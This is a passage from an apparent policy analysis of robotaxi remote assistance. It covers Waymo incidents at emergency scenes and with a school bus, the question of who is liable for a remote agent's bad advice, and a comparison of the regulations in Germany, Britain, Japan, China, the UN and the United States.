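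Problems can also go undetected when no collision triggers an alert. By mid-July 2026, according to Transport Topics (2026), Waymo had recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended its freeway service after some cars drove through construction zones at speed. A car that does this has not stopped and requested advice, and it could be through the zone before a remote agent noticed. The lasting fix is to change the software so that it recognises the zone.

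### Cars in the way of ambulances and fire crews

These limits have caused the most public trouble at emergency scenes. In early March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that a police officer, in contact with Waymo, needed nearly a minute to disengage the ADS and drive the car into a parking garage. Waymo said the whole episode lasted less than three minutes. The ambulance found another route. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026), a spokesperson for the ambulance service said the delay had no significant effect on patient care.

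In a second obstruction that night, four or five Waymo cars stacked up at a junction, with ambulances backing up behind them. Firefighters and police tried for several minutes to wave the cars on while the traffic light went through several cycles. The Austin Chronicle reports that the cars moved only after the responders contacted Waymo's remote assistance. Hand signals are a standard example of an ambiguity that a remote person can resolve, and remote staff apparently resolved it here. But the responders had already lost several minutes, and then had to spend more time on a call. Several cars stuck at once may also need several remote agents, a problem that becomes much worse if a whole fleet stops.

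Reaching a human does not always end the delay. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Blocks Emergency Crews During Deadly Dallas Explosion* (2026) reports that a Waymo car blocked crews at a fatal gas explosion for more than three minutes, and that a remote worker added to the delay by asking for an officer's identification. The report is an AI-generated summary of news coverage, so the details deserve some caution. A company has reason to check who is asking, since an impostor could otherwise have its cars moved. At a fire, the check needs to take seconds, so the company probably has to agree on a method with the emergency services beforehand.

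On 8 July 2026 NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to developers of driverless vehicles about what he called a clear pattern of interference with first responders. He described vehicles that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones (NHTSA, 2026). Morrison told companies to put their resources into fixing this immediately and announced meetings by the end of the month to hear their solutions.

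He called the problem a "functional insufficiency", safety engineers' term for a system that works as designed but whose design cannot cope with the situation. He rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare edge cases. The letter does not mention remote operators. He expects the vehicle's own technology to detect the scene and get out of the way. This seems right for the worst incidents. A faster telephone line to Waymo would have shortened the queue in Austin, but it would not stop a car from driving into a fire scene.

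The letter's demand is forceful but short on specifics. Morrison did not name a company, although Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) says he clearly meant Waymo, which by then was running driverless cars in 11 American cities. He set no test for vehicles to pass and no deadline for a fix. He reminded companies that human drivers who obstruct emergency crews face fines and even jail, but did not specify a penalty for a company whose car does the same.

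A binding requirement may follow. NHTSA's announcement of the letter, *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, said the agency had already started work on performance standards for automated vehicles and on its first major safety guidance for their developers since 2017. A week later, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the government was working on requirements for how such vehicles behave on the road. Morrison warned that, in the meantime, NHTSA would use its existing enforcement powers against developers that leave significant safety problems unfixed.

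## Who is responsible when the advice is wrong?

Most companies that run driverless vehicles have a short argument for why a remote operator's mistake is not a driving mistake. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The automated driving system (ADS) performs the whole dynamic driving task, even while a person is helping it.
2. The ADS can reject any advice that the person gives.
3. The person therefore only supplies information, and the ADS remains responsible for safety.

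Motional comes closest to explaining every step. It wrote to Senator Markey that control never passes from the ADS to a remote agent, and that the ADS itself evaluates each manoeuvre. Interiano made the same argument about Aurora's lorries, relying on the industry best practice that Aurora helped write.

If the argument is sound, a company can staff an operations centre much like a help desk, because nobody there is doing anything as dangerous as driving. Otherwise, people who do not count as drivers are making some of the driving decisions.

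The argument fits Tesla least well. Tesla's operators can take direct control of a car, and when they do, the first premise is false. Even when they only give advice, they are, according to Tesla's letter, "responsible for ensuring safe trip progression" once a car has asked for help.

### A wrong answer in Austin

The best-documented test of the argument is an incident in Austin, Texas, at about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right-hand lane to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms, hinged signs that swing out from the driver's side, were extended. The street has two through lanes in each direction and no central divider. It was daylight and the weather was clear.

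An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle, travelling in the Waymo's direction, passed the bus before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then passed the bus while the stop arms were still out. The vehicle behind it did the same, and there was no crash.

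The software had therefore stopped correctly, when several other vehicles did not, and had sent a sensible query to a human. The vehicle then passed illegally because of the human's answer.

Waymo cars had passed school buses before, but for a different reason. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), after stopping for a bus, the ADS sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to get out of the way. Waymo traced this behaviour to a software release that it deployed widely in mid-September 2025, linked 12 traffic citations to it, and finished installing a correction on 17 November. The account does not mention a remote operator. The car on East Oltorf Street should have had the correction, and it did stop and wait, but the correction could not prevent a person from telling the car that there was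 nothing to wait for.

The NTSB's account is preliminary, and the board has not determined a probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months and warned against guessing the root cause before then. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that investigators have since added a case from 25 March.

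NHTSA opened a further inquiry on 9 November 2026, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the school bus violations happened after Waymo said it had corrected the software, and NHTSA wants to know why. The inquiry may show how many of the violations involved a remote agent. So far the NTSB has described a remote agent giving a wrong answer only in the 12 January case. Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (2026).

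Nobody has publicly explained why the agent answered "No". Markey's office asked whether the agent lacked a US driving licence or was looking at outdated images. A missing US licence seems unlikely, because the Waymo agents who hold foreign licences work overseas and this one was in Michigan. Network delay alone also seems an unlikely cause, because a delay of a fraction of a second matters little when the bus had been standing long enough for four vehicles to pass it.

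The wording of the question may have contributed. It combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active, so a "No" could apply to either. It also doesn't indicate that the car will drive on if the answer is no. An agent who thinks the task is just labelling could well be less careful than one who reads "May I pass this bus?"

### Could the car have rejected the answer?

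Waymo's letter describes the ADS as designed to refuse "path suggestions that are unsafe". A car can check a suggested path against its sensors, but this car had requested help with the bus's signals, not a path. It did so because its own perception of the signals was uncertain, so it had only weak evidence against which to check the answer.

Some invented numbers show how far a car might reasonably defer to the agent. Suppose the software puts the chance that the signals are active at 50%, and agents answer this kind of question correctly 99% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active falls to 1%. The rule is

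odds after a "No" = odds before × (1 − a) / a

where a is the agent's accuracy and the odds are those of active signals. Now suppose the software had been fairly sure of active signals, at 90%, which is odds of 9 to 1. A "No" brings the odds down to 9 × 0.01 / 0.99, or 1 to 11, which is a chance of about 8%. The more accurate the agents usually are, the more weight the car should give to their answers, and the less often it will reject the rare wrong one.

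A designer can still make the car cautious. Waiting behind a bus delays the car by perhaps a minute, so an 8% chance that children are boarding is far too high to justify passing. The company could require a second agent to confirm any answer that lets a car pass a school bus. With the same numbers, a second "No" would cut the chance from 8% to about 0.1%. The real reduction would be smaller, because two people looking at the same unclear picture may make the same mistake.

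In an earlier case, in January 2024, a Waymo car drove through a red light because a remote operator had given it an incorrect command, according to Koopman. A moped rider who had a green light fell and slid, presumably in reaction to the car entering the junction. No injuries were reported. Koopman relies on a Forbes article for the operator's role, so this case is less well documented than the one in Austin. The difficulty is the same, however, because a car cannot verify the colour of a light by checking its path for obstacles.

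The companies' best reply is that collision avoidance stays on even when a car is given a wrong fact. In the December 2025 recall report, Waymo noted that the sensors its cars use to detect people kept working as the cars drove past school buses, and that no car hit anyone. A reader commenting on Koopman's essay similarly suggested letting a remote operator relax the rules a car normally follows, but never its basic protection against hitting things.

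This safeguard probably makes most wrong answers much less dangerous, but it leaves a gap in both cases. The moped rider seems to have fallen without contact with the car. Traffic has to stop for a school bus because a child may come out from behind it too late for any driver to brake. Claims Journal reports that in another of the Austin incidents, a Waymo stopped briefly and then drove on while a pupil was crossing the street.

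### Was the ADS doing all the driving?

The Austin case is also a problem for the first premise. The agent who decided whether the bus was signalling did a small part of the driving task, as does an assistant who identifies an empty bag in the road.

Koopman goes further and draws the line by whether the remote person's decision can harm other road users, rather than by the usual test of "whether there is a remote steering wheel". He points out that a remote assistant may have to decide whether a car can enter the oncoming lane to pass an obstruction, or whether it is safe to move after a crash that might have involved a pedestrian. A mistake in either case could kill someone, even though the assistant never touches a control.

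As it stands, this test is too broad. A dispatcher who sends a lorry down a flooded road can cause harm, and so can an engineer who enters the wrong speed limit on a map, but nobody calls either of them a driver. Aurora compared its remote specialists to dispatchers. The comparison fails because a lorry driver who reaches the flood can see the water and stop, and a court can hold that driver responsible for carrying on. The Waymo in Austin had already reached the bus, with its cameras pointed at it, and was still uncertain. After the agent answered, no better-informed driver was there to catch the mistake.

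A narrower version of Koopman's test would therefore be whether the vehicle acts on the answer immediately, without better evidence of its own. The Austin agent's answer meets this test, but a dispatcher's instruction normally does not. A path the car can check against its sensors falls somewhere in between.

Nearly six weeks before the incident, NHTSA was already asking about remote assistance as well as the vehicle. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo dated 3 December, the agency defined the system under investigation to include related systems "on or off the vehicle". It asked for the criteria that "either the ADS or remote assistance" uses to determine whether a car may proceed despite a stopped school bus, a decision that software and people share. It also asked for video of any remote assistance in the incidents it was investigating, and for an explanation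 of how Waymo designs changes to the agents' interface.

Waymo has since given its remote staff more to do in a dangerous setting. After its cars drove through freeway construction zones, the company corrected the software. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) also lists operational changes, including "more Remote Assistance capability" for a car that has entered such a zone. Waymo does not describe the new capability, but an agent who helps a car in freeway roadworks has some part in keeping people safe, even if the ADS does all the steering.

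### Who should answer for the harm?

The argument reaches its conclusion by using "responsible" in two senses. When a company calls its ADS responsible for safety, it mostly means that the ADS performs the task, just as a thermostat is responsible for a room's temperature. In law and in ordinary speech, a responsible party also has to explain what happened, pay for the damage or accept a penalty, and software can do none of these. Even if both premises were true, somebody would still have to decide which person or company answers for the harm.

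Koopman thinks the industry profits from leaving the question of responsibility open. He imagines a robotaxi at night that cannot tell whether the light is red or whether a vague shape on the crossing is a pedestrian. An untrained, sleep-deprived operator in another country, with a timer running on the call, answers that the light is green and the shape is a shadow. The car kills the pedestrian. Koopman argues that under some American state laws nobody would be responsible for the death, because the law treats the automated driving system as the driver and the operator has been told that safety is not part of the job.

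The story combines many failures, and the companies' letters describe far better screening and training than this operator received. But Koopman's economic point does not depend on those details. If a company is not held responsible for bad advice, it has a reason to buy the cheapest advice, and its more careful competitors will face price pressure. He expects someone will eventually give the job to a chatbot.

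Of the two remedies he discusses, he prefers making the manufacturer of the ADS responsible for any negligent driving while the ADS is engaged, including when the ADS accepts bad advice. If the ADS cannot handle a situation, it should hand over completely to a qualified human driver, so that either the computer or a person is fully in charge at every moment.

The other remedy is to make remote assistants liable for negligent advice. They would need at least a driving licence, performance monitoring, a good enough view of the scene and enough control over what the vehicle does. Koopman strongly advises against this because it would turn the assistant into a "moral crumple zone".

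A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash so that the people inside do not take the full force. A moral crumple zone is a person in an automated system who takes the blame when the system goes wrong, which protects the system's reputation and the company behind it. This person often has little power over the outcome, but they are easy to blame because they made the last visible decision.

The agent in Novi was in roughly this position. The agent gave a wrong answer, but presumably did not write the question, choose the camera views or decide that a single "No" would release the car. Two days after the NTSB published its account, with the cause still undetermined, the trade magazine School Bus Fleet ran a story headlined *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). Anyone who read only the headline would have concluded that the investigation was over and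 that the agent had caused the illegal pass.

Companies' own discipline can also place responsibility on the individual agent. Waymo measures its agents on correctness and handling time, and its letter says it "imposes instant decertification for mistakes", with retraining before an agent returns to work. May Mobility dismisses agents whose errors persist or are severe enough. Aurora, by contrast, said it investigates how an error happened and may change its tools or procedures as a result. Taking an agent who makes mistakes off live work is reasonable, but if the company does nothing else, the next agent will get the same badly worded question on the same screen.

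The two remedies also give companies different reasons to ask for help. If operators were liable, a company could reduce its own liability by having its cars ask more questions, since each answer would shift some of the blame to the operator who gave it. If the manufacturer is liable, it is responsible for a wrong move whether or not the car asked first, so it has no reason to have the car ask just to shift blame or to avoid asking when a person could help. This seems a better argument for Koopman's preference than his story about the pedestrian.

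Holding the manufacturer liable does not have to excuse an agent who is drunk or reckless. Koopman would keep remote staff legally responsible for their own negligence and would prevent companies from using contractors to escape liability. The restriction on contractors matters for Waymo, which oversees its agents in the Philippines through outside vendors, although it told Markey that it also supervises them directly.

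### Logs, an audit and the cost of drivers

The companies cite their records as well as the veto in their defence. All seven told Markey that they record what their remote staff do. Aurora links each recorded session to the specialist's user identification, and May Mobility records agents' screens throughout their shifts. A company can use such records to establish who gave which answer and what the vehicle did next. Koopman wants states to require such logs.

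Such records were useful in the Austin case because they let the NTSB report the exact question and the reply. The case also shows the limits of leaving the records with the companies. When Waymo replied to Markey five weeks after its car passed the bus, it declined to answer his question about crashes and near misses involving remote assistance because the information was confidential. The public learned about the agent's "No" from the NTSB two weeks later.

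Waymo also points to a 2025 audit of its remote assistance programme by the certification organisation TÜV SÜD. The auditors spent several days at one of Waymo's centres watching training and daily operations, and assessed whether the work met the definition of remote assistance or amounted to remote driving. According to Waymo's letter, the audit confirmed that the programme follows the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's best practice. Waymo believes it was the first company to undergo such an audit.

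An outside review of training is useful, and the other six companies reported nothing comparable. But the auditors measured Waymo against a definition written by the industry, so their finding that agents give assistance doesn't show whether that definition assigns responsibility correctly. Waymo's summary does not include how often agents answer correctly or how often the cars catch a wrong answer. Even if Waymo fully followed the best practice, an agent could still send the reply that its car received in Austin a few weeks or months later.

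Waymo also defends its cars by comparing them with human drivers. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in January that none of the bus incidents had involved a collision, and that the company was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers (*Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps*, Claims Journal, 2026). Koopman instead made a rough calculation of traffic violations and found Waymo's record much worse than human drivers', perhaps ten times worse. The two may be measuring different things, since a car could break the rule more often and still hit fewer children. Even if Waymo's cars were safer on average, that would not settle who is responsible for a particular wrong reply, just as a good driving record does not excuse a driver who illegally passes a school bus.

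The strongest objection to Koopman's proposal is its cost. If a qualified human driver had to take over completely whenever the ADS could not cope, companies would need remote drivers who each had a fast, reliable link and gave one vehicle their full attention. Waymo says it has never used remote driving because it is far more sensitive to latency than remote advice, and Tesla's remote operators have hit stationary objects at less than 10 mph. Koopman accepts that remote driving will often be infeasible, and in those cases he wants a safety driver in the vehicle. That would remove the main commercial reason for a driverless taxi. Requiring a driver to take over also seems excessive when the car only needs somebody to recognise an empty bag.

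But Koopman's liability rule does not depend on his handover rule. A law could hold the company liable for bad advice and still allow remote staff to advise the car. The agent would still advise and the ADS would still drive, but the company could no longer escape liability by blaming one instead of the other. Employers in many other trades already pay for their staff's mistakes, and only the company can reword the question sent to the agent, improve the camera view and change how the car uses the answer. These are reasons to hold the company liable, though companies may object to paying for every mistake their staff make.

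The table lists the main duties as the companies describe them. Cells are marked "Disputed" where critics challenge that account or the Austin case casts doubt on it. Some of an operator's duties are undisputed, such as calling 911 after a crash, as an agent did in Santa Monica.

| Duty | ADS | Remote operator | Company | Field crew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer, brake and avoid collisions | Does all of it | None, except when a Tesla operator takes direct control | Designs and tests the ADS | Only when driving the vehicle by hand |
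| Notice that the vehicle needs help | Detects the problem and sends a request | Little in most designs; Zoox's staff also monitor the fleet | Sets what triggers a request | None |
| Establish the facts of a scene | Disputed: companies say it decides for itself, but in Austin it acted on the agent's answer | Disputed: companies call the answer information; Koopman calls it a driving decision | Designs the questions and trains staff | Looks in person, if sent |
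| Reject bad advice | Can check paths against its sensors. Disputed for facts it was unsure of | None | Tests that the checks work | None |
| Respond to a crash | Stops or pulls over | Calls emergency services, talks to police and riders | Keeps records and reports to regulators | Recovers the vehicle |
| Answer for harm caused by bad advice | Disputed: companies call it responsible, but it cannot pay or accept a penalty | Disputed: Koopman accepts liability for negligence but warns against making operators the main target | Disputed: Koopman would hold the manufacturer primarily responsible; the companies' letters do not address liability | None |

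## What does the law require of remote operators?

American law hardly mentions remote operators who give robotaxis bad advice. German law requires a driverless vehicle in regular service to have a qualified human supervisor, lists what that supervisor must be able to do, and specifies who pays if the vehicle causes harm. Most other countries that allow driverless vehicles regulate remote operators more than the United States does but less than Germany.

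The table compares the main sets of rules. "Keeper" is the German legal term for whoever runs a vehicle on their own account. For a robotaxi, this is normally the operating company.

| Rules | Must there be a remote human? | What must they be able to do? | What qualifications? | Who is liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, Level 4 | Yes, a technical supervisor | Approve manoeuvres and deactivate the system | Technical qualification, manufacturer's training, driving licence | Keeper, even without fault; supervisor if negligent; manufacturer for defects |
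| Germany, remote driving | Yes, a driver inside Germany | Drive one vehicle at a time | Age 21, three years' licence, training | Keeper, even without fault; driver, unless they prove they took care |
| Great Britain | A licensed company must oversee trips with no responsible person on board | Left to regulations | Left to regulations | Insurer pays first |
| California | Yes for driverless testing, since 2018 | Monitor the vehicle and talk to its occupants | Licensing and training rules for remote drivers and assistants | Police can cite the company for traffic violations |
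| Japan | Yes, unless the supervisor is on board | Monitor the service and respond to crashes | Training; no driving licence | Whoever runs the vehicle |
| China | Yes, where a city lets remote staff replace those on board | Depends on national guidance and city rules | Depends on national guidance and city rules | In Shenzhen, the owner or manager |
| Draft UN regulation | Remote assistance not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Left to national law |

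### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany changed its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow Level 4 vehicles in operating areas approved by the authorities. *Autonomes Fahren* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026), a report by the German parliament's research service, explains that the Act replaces the driver with a technical supervisor, who must be a human being, not a company. The supervisor can deactivate the vehicle's autonomous function and approve manoeuvres for it. The vehicle must be able to drive without constant monitoring, so the supervisor's role is closer to being on call than to watching the vehicle continuously.

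When a delivery van blocks a lane beside a solid centre line and a Level 4 car cannot pass without breaking a traffic rule, German law requires the car to enter a minimal risk condition with its hazard lights on. The car then proposes possible manoeuvres to the supervisor and sends the data needed to judge them. It must check any manoeuvre the supervisor specifies and must not carry it out if it would endanger people.

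The supervisor or a passenger can deactivate the autonomous function at any time. The car must then bring itself to a safe stop, so that it is not left without a driver in moving traffic. It must also do this if it loses its radio link or detects unauthorised access to that link.

This procedure differs from the one in Austin, where Waymo's car sent a query about whether a school bus had active signals and then acted on the answer. A German supervisor approves an action, and so knows what the car will do next. The car's duty to refuse manoeuvres that would endanger people might not have prevented the illegal pass, because a car that detected no child near the bus might not have refused.

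The detailed requirements are in the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's ordinance, *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), last amended in May 2026. A keeper who applies for an operating area has to show that a person can approve manoeuvres and deactivate the system in that area at all times. If the keeper can no longer guarantee this, the authority must withdraw the permit.

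The ordinance also makes restarting a vehicle slower than it is at Waymo. Before a vehicle may leave its minimal risk condition, the supervisor must investigate what triggered the stop and whether it was necessary, and record the result. If a defect caused the stop, the supervisor must take over the driving manually until the defect is fixed. A stopped vehicle that endangers traffic must leave the road immediately, and the investigation takes place afterwards using the stored data. This exception matters at emergency scenes, where a long investigation would delay an ambulance.

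### Does a supervisor need to be an engineer?

A technical supervisor needs a degree, or a state technician's certificate, in mechanical, automotive, electrical or aerospace engineering. They must also complete the manufacturer's training for the vehicle, hold a driving licence of the right class, have no more than three penalty points and pass a check of their criminal and driving records.

With the keeper's consent, a supervisor may use assistants, who need not meet this standard but must have at least three years' professional experience in transport or the motor trade. The manufacturer must train them at least once a year, and the training must end with a practical test that includes simulated breakdowns. Assistants need a driving licence of the right class if they approve manoeuvres or drive the vehicle manually.

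German companies object to these requirements. A 2024 study by the Fraunhofer research organisation, summarised in the parliamentary report, found that companies considered the required qualifications too high. The car parts maker Continental wants simpler monitoring duties, and the technology association Bitkom wants rules on technical supervision that are practical for larger fleets (*Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten*, 2026).

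The companies have a point about everyday requests, since an engineering degree is little help in judging whether a van driver is about to move off. It is more useful for deciding whether a sensor fault makes a car unsafe to restart, which is also part of the supervisor's job. It seems sensible to let experienced assistants handle the traffic questions and make a qualified supervisor responsible for the faults, and the ordinance already permits this. The annual training and tests would still cost a large operations centre a lot.

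### Who pays in Germany?

If a supervisor carelessly approves a manoeuvre and the car injures a cyclist, the cyclist can claim directly from the keeper's insurer. The keeper is liable even if they did nothing wrong, and a software fault is normally no excuse. For injuries caused by automated driving, the law doubles the usual limit on this liability to €10 million.

The supervisor can be personally liable too, but only under the general law of negligence. In Germany, a human driver is presumed to be at fault unless they prove otherwise, but a technical supervisor is not. The cyclist does not need to blame the supervisor to receive compensation, which reduces the risk that a low-paid employee becomes the moral crumple zone Koopman describes.

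The insurer may try to recover its money from the manufacturer. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, such claims often fail because software defects are hard to prove and insurers have limited access to the vehicle's data. A new European directive should help, since it explicitly treats software as a product and eases the burden of proof in technically complex cases. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. Germany's system protects the victim well, but the company best able to correct the software is less certain to bear the cost.

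The German system also has almost no record in practice. On 27 April 2026, the federal vehicle authority said that no vehicle in Germany held a Level 4 operating permit. It had approved about 250 vehicles for testing Level 3 or 4 functions, but tests of autonomous driving require a technical supervisor on site. Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen were both aiming to start robotaxi services in 2026. Until such services have run for some time, nobody can tell whether Germany's remote supervisors make fewer mistakes than American remote assistants.

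### A separate German law for remote driving

A technical supervisor who approves a manoeuvre is not driving. Germany has a second set of rules for people who steer a vehicle remotely, the Bundesministerium für Verkehr's *Straßenverkehr-Fernlenk-Verordnung* (2025). It came into force on 1 December 2025 and expires at the end of November 2030.

The ordinance treats the remote operator as the vehicle's driver whenever they are steering it or should be. The operator and the equipment must be in Germany, and the operator may drive only one vehicle at a time. Operators must be at least 21, be employed by the vehicle's keeper, and have held a European Union, European Economic Area or Swiss licence for three years without a break. They must also meet the medical standard for drivers who carry passengers. Their training covers network delay, the nausea that screens can cause, and how to hand control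 back. Limits on driving hours also apply.

CMS's *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren* explains that the company running the system counts as the vehicle's keeper and is liable even without fault. The remote driver has the same liability as a driver on board, including the presumption of fault. German law is therefore harsher on a person who steers remotely than on one who approves a path, even if their decisions are equally dangerous. This distinction is defensible because a Level 4 car must check the path a person approves, while a remote driver's steering may not be checked at all.

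The ordinance also does something that no American federal rule does: it sets a limit on delay. The time from camera to screen, added to the time from the driver's controls to the vehicle's steering or brakes, should not exceed 0.2 seconds. If it does, the driver must slow down so that the vehicle travels no further during the delay than it would have in 0.2 seconds. The permitted speed is

v₂ = v₁ × 0.2 / L

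where v₁ is the speed when the delay passes the limit and L is the new delay in seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels 2.78 m in 0.2 seconds. If the delay rises to 0.25 seconds, the driver has to slow to 40 km/h.

Motional's reported delays in the two directions add up to 0.38 seconds. If someone drove a car remotely with that delay, the German formula would reduce the permitted speed from 50 km/h to about 26 km/h. Motional's staff only give advice, so the limit would not apply to them.

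### Great Britain, Japan and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes companies responsible instead of prescribing a particular human supervisor. An "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for how the vehicle drives. If nobody on board is responsible for the trip, a licensed operator must oversee it. Under the Act, a vehicle counts as driving autonomously only if equipment on board controls it and nobody is watching the vehicle or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A company therefore cannot get approval for a car that relies on a remote person watching it, ready to stop it immediately.

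The Act leaves most duties of the remote staff to regulations. The permanent licensing system for operators is not yet in place. The British government aims to have the full system working in the second half of 2027, with permits for pilot passenger services from spring 2026. The law on compensation is more settled. Under an Act of 2018, the insurer pays a person injured by an automated vehicle that was driving itself, and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible.

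Japan has allowed Level 4 services since April 2023 under an amended Road Traffic Act. A company needs a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission and must appoint a supervisor, who either travels in the vehicle or monitors it remotely. The supervisor must make sure the monitoring equipment works, stop the service if it does not, and call for help and send staff after a crash. Since the supervisor does not drive, the law requires training but no driving licence. Germany requires a licence for broadly similar work, and there is no good evidence yet on which rule is right.

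China relies on national guidance and city rules. The transport ministry's trial guidelines of December 2023 let fully driverless taxis use remote safety staff instead of someone on board, if the city government agrees and the taxis stay in designated areas. Cities can also set liability rules. In Shenzhen, the owner or manager of a fully driverless car compensates victims when the car is at fault, and may then claim against the manufacturer if a defect caused the crash. A company's remote staff can therefore have different duties in different cities.

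### The new UN regulation

A United Nations forum on vehicle rules approved the first global regulations for automated driving systems in June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes the regulations' common safety requirements and the shared method for checking that vehicles meet them. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), manufacturers will have to run a safety management system and present a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence.

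What is to become UN Regulation 185 cannot be in force before 2027, so headlines about its adoption were slightly early. The UN Secretary-General received the draft on 28 July 2026, and a formal notice gives member countries six months to object (United Nations, 2026).

The first version of the ADS working group's rules will not settle much about remote staff. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG*, a summary of the group's plans, lists remote assistance among the subjects that version does not address. A manufacturer whose cars depend on remote advice might have to cover that advice in its safety case. But without agreed rules, two countries could examine the same operations centre and impose different requirements.

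### The gap in the United States

In the United States, the federal government sets safety standards for vehicles, while the states license drivers and write the traffic rules. This division suits ordinary cars, but a remote assistant is not part of the vehicle and, according to most of the companies, is not a driver either. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey concluded in March 2026 that no federal standards governed remote assistance.

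NHTSA's planned performance standards may not close this gap, because vehicle standards would not by themselves set qualifications for the people who advise the vehicles. The agency can investigate remote assistance after something goes wrong, as it did when it questioned Waymo about school buses. Congress could close the gap, but any federal bill would be contested. American transport unions opposed one autonomous vehicle bill over safety concerns, according to Autonomous Vehicle International.

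For now, more of the rules come from the states. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) wrote in its letters to the companies that Florida requires remote operators to hold a driving licence and is the only state that requires them to be in the United States. A company with agents abroad would have to send requests from cars in Florida to staff in the United States, unless it could persuade the state that an adviser is not an operator. The office cites a 2020 paper for the claim about Florida, so the claim is weak evidence that no other state has since added a similar requirement.

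California's new rules set licensing and training requirements for both remote drivers and remote assistants, as reported in Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the rules on 28 April, and a briefing paper for lawmakers, California Assembly Transportation Committee (2026), calls them the most significant update since the state first allowed driverless testing and deployment in 2018. The 2018 rules already required companies testing cars without a driver to have a remote operator with the right class of licence. Companies can no longer avoid regulation of their staff by calling them assistants, though some of the new provisions took effect immediately and others over the following months.

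Under the rules, police will also be able to cite a company for a moving violation when no human driver is in the car (Rodriguez, 2026, *Driverless cars can now get citations*). If a car in California illegally passed a school bus because an agent gave a wrong answer, the citation would go to the company. The company could not argue that there was nobody to cite, although the citation would not compensate an injured person.

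Better reporting may be just as important. In 2021 a former Waymo operator reportedly said they had to intervene about 30 times a day, but Waymo had reported only 21 "disengagements" in more than 600,000 miles of driving in 2020. Markey's office could not explain the difference. It may arise because a disengagement means switching off the automated system, which stays on when a car receives advice. Transport Topics reports that companies will now have to report more about system failures and immobilised vehicles. Those figures would still exclude requests for help from moving cars, but they should show how often cars get stuck.

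### Should the operators be in another country?

About half of Waymo's remote agents work in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licences. The other six companies Markey questioned do not use staff abroad. Waymo relies on its training and reserves the most complicated events for its Event Response Team in the United States.

The critics' first objection, made by Markey's office, is that a foreign licence cannot replace an American test because traffic rules differ between countries. For example, drivers in many countries never have to stop for a school bus on the other side of the road. However, the agent who gave the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin worked in Michigan, so hiring staff in the United States would not have prevented the best-known error. This case does not show that overseas agents are as accurate as American ones.

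A licence is also an imperfect measure of what a remote assistant knows. All of Motional's remote staff hold American licences except a few who cannot get one because of a physical disability, and someone who cannot operate the pedals may still understand a junction well. A test on American traffic rules, taken on the screens assistants use at work, would measure the relevant knowledge more directly than either country's licence. Waymo could strengthen its case by publishing error rates for each of its centres, but it has not done so.

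Jurisdiction is a better reason to worry about staff abroad. Markey's office points out that they may be subject to foreign laws instead of American rules on cybersecurity and data protection. An American investigator can demand records from Waymo in California, but would find it harder to inspect a contractor's office in the Philippines or compel its employees to testify. In 2023 the Law Commission, the British legal reform body, advised banning remote driving from abroad for a similar reason, and Germany requires remote drivers to be in the country. Both positions concern people who drive. Germany's qualification rules for technical supervisors, who only approve manoeuvres or switch the system off, do not require them to work in Germany.

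The same office warns that hostile actors could seize an overseas centre and gain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles". This seems exaggerated for Waymo's cars, because its overseas agents can only send advice and Waymo does not let them use its tool for moving a stopped car. A hostile agent overseas could still give a car false information or strand it in traffic, but a hostile agent in Michigan could do the same. American authorities have more difficulty protecting buildings and vetting staff overseas, which is a reason for stricter checks there even if it does not justify a ban.

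According to the February letters, no federal or state law explicitly required remote operators to be sober at work, wherever they were based. The companies may well have their own sobriety rules, but police can't enforce an employer's policy. German law treats remote drivers as drivers, so ordinary drink-driving law covers them.

### What the connected-vehicle rule covers

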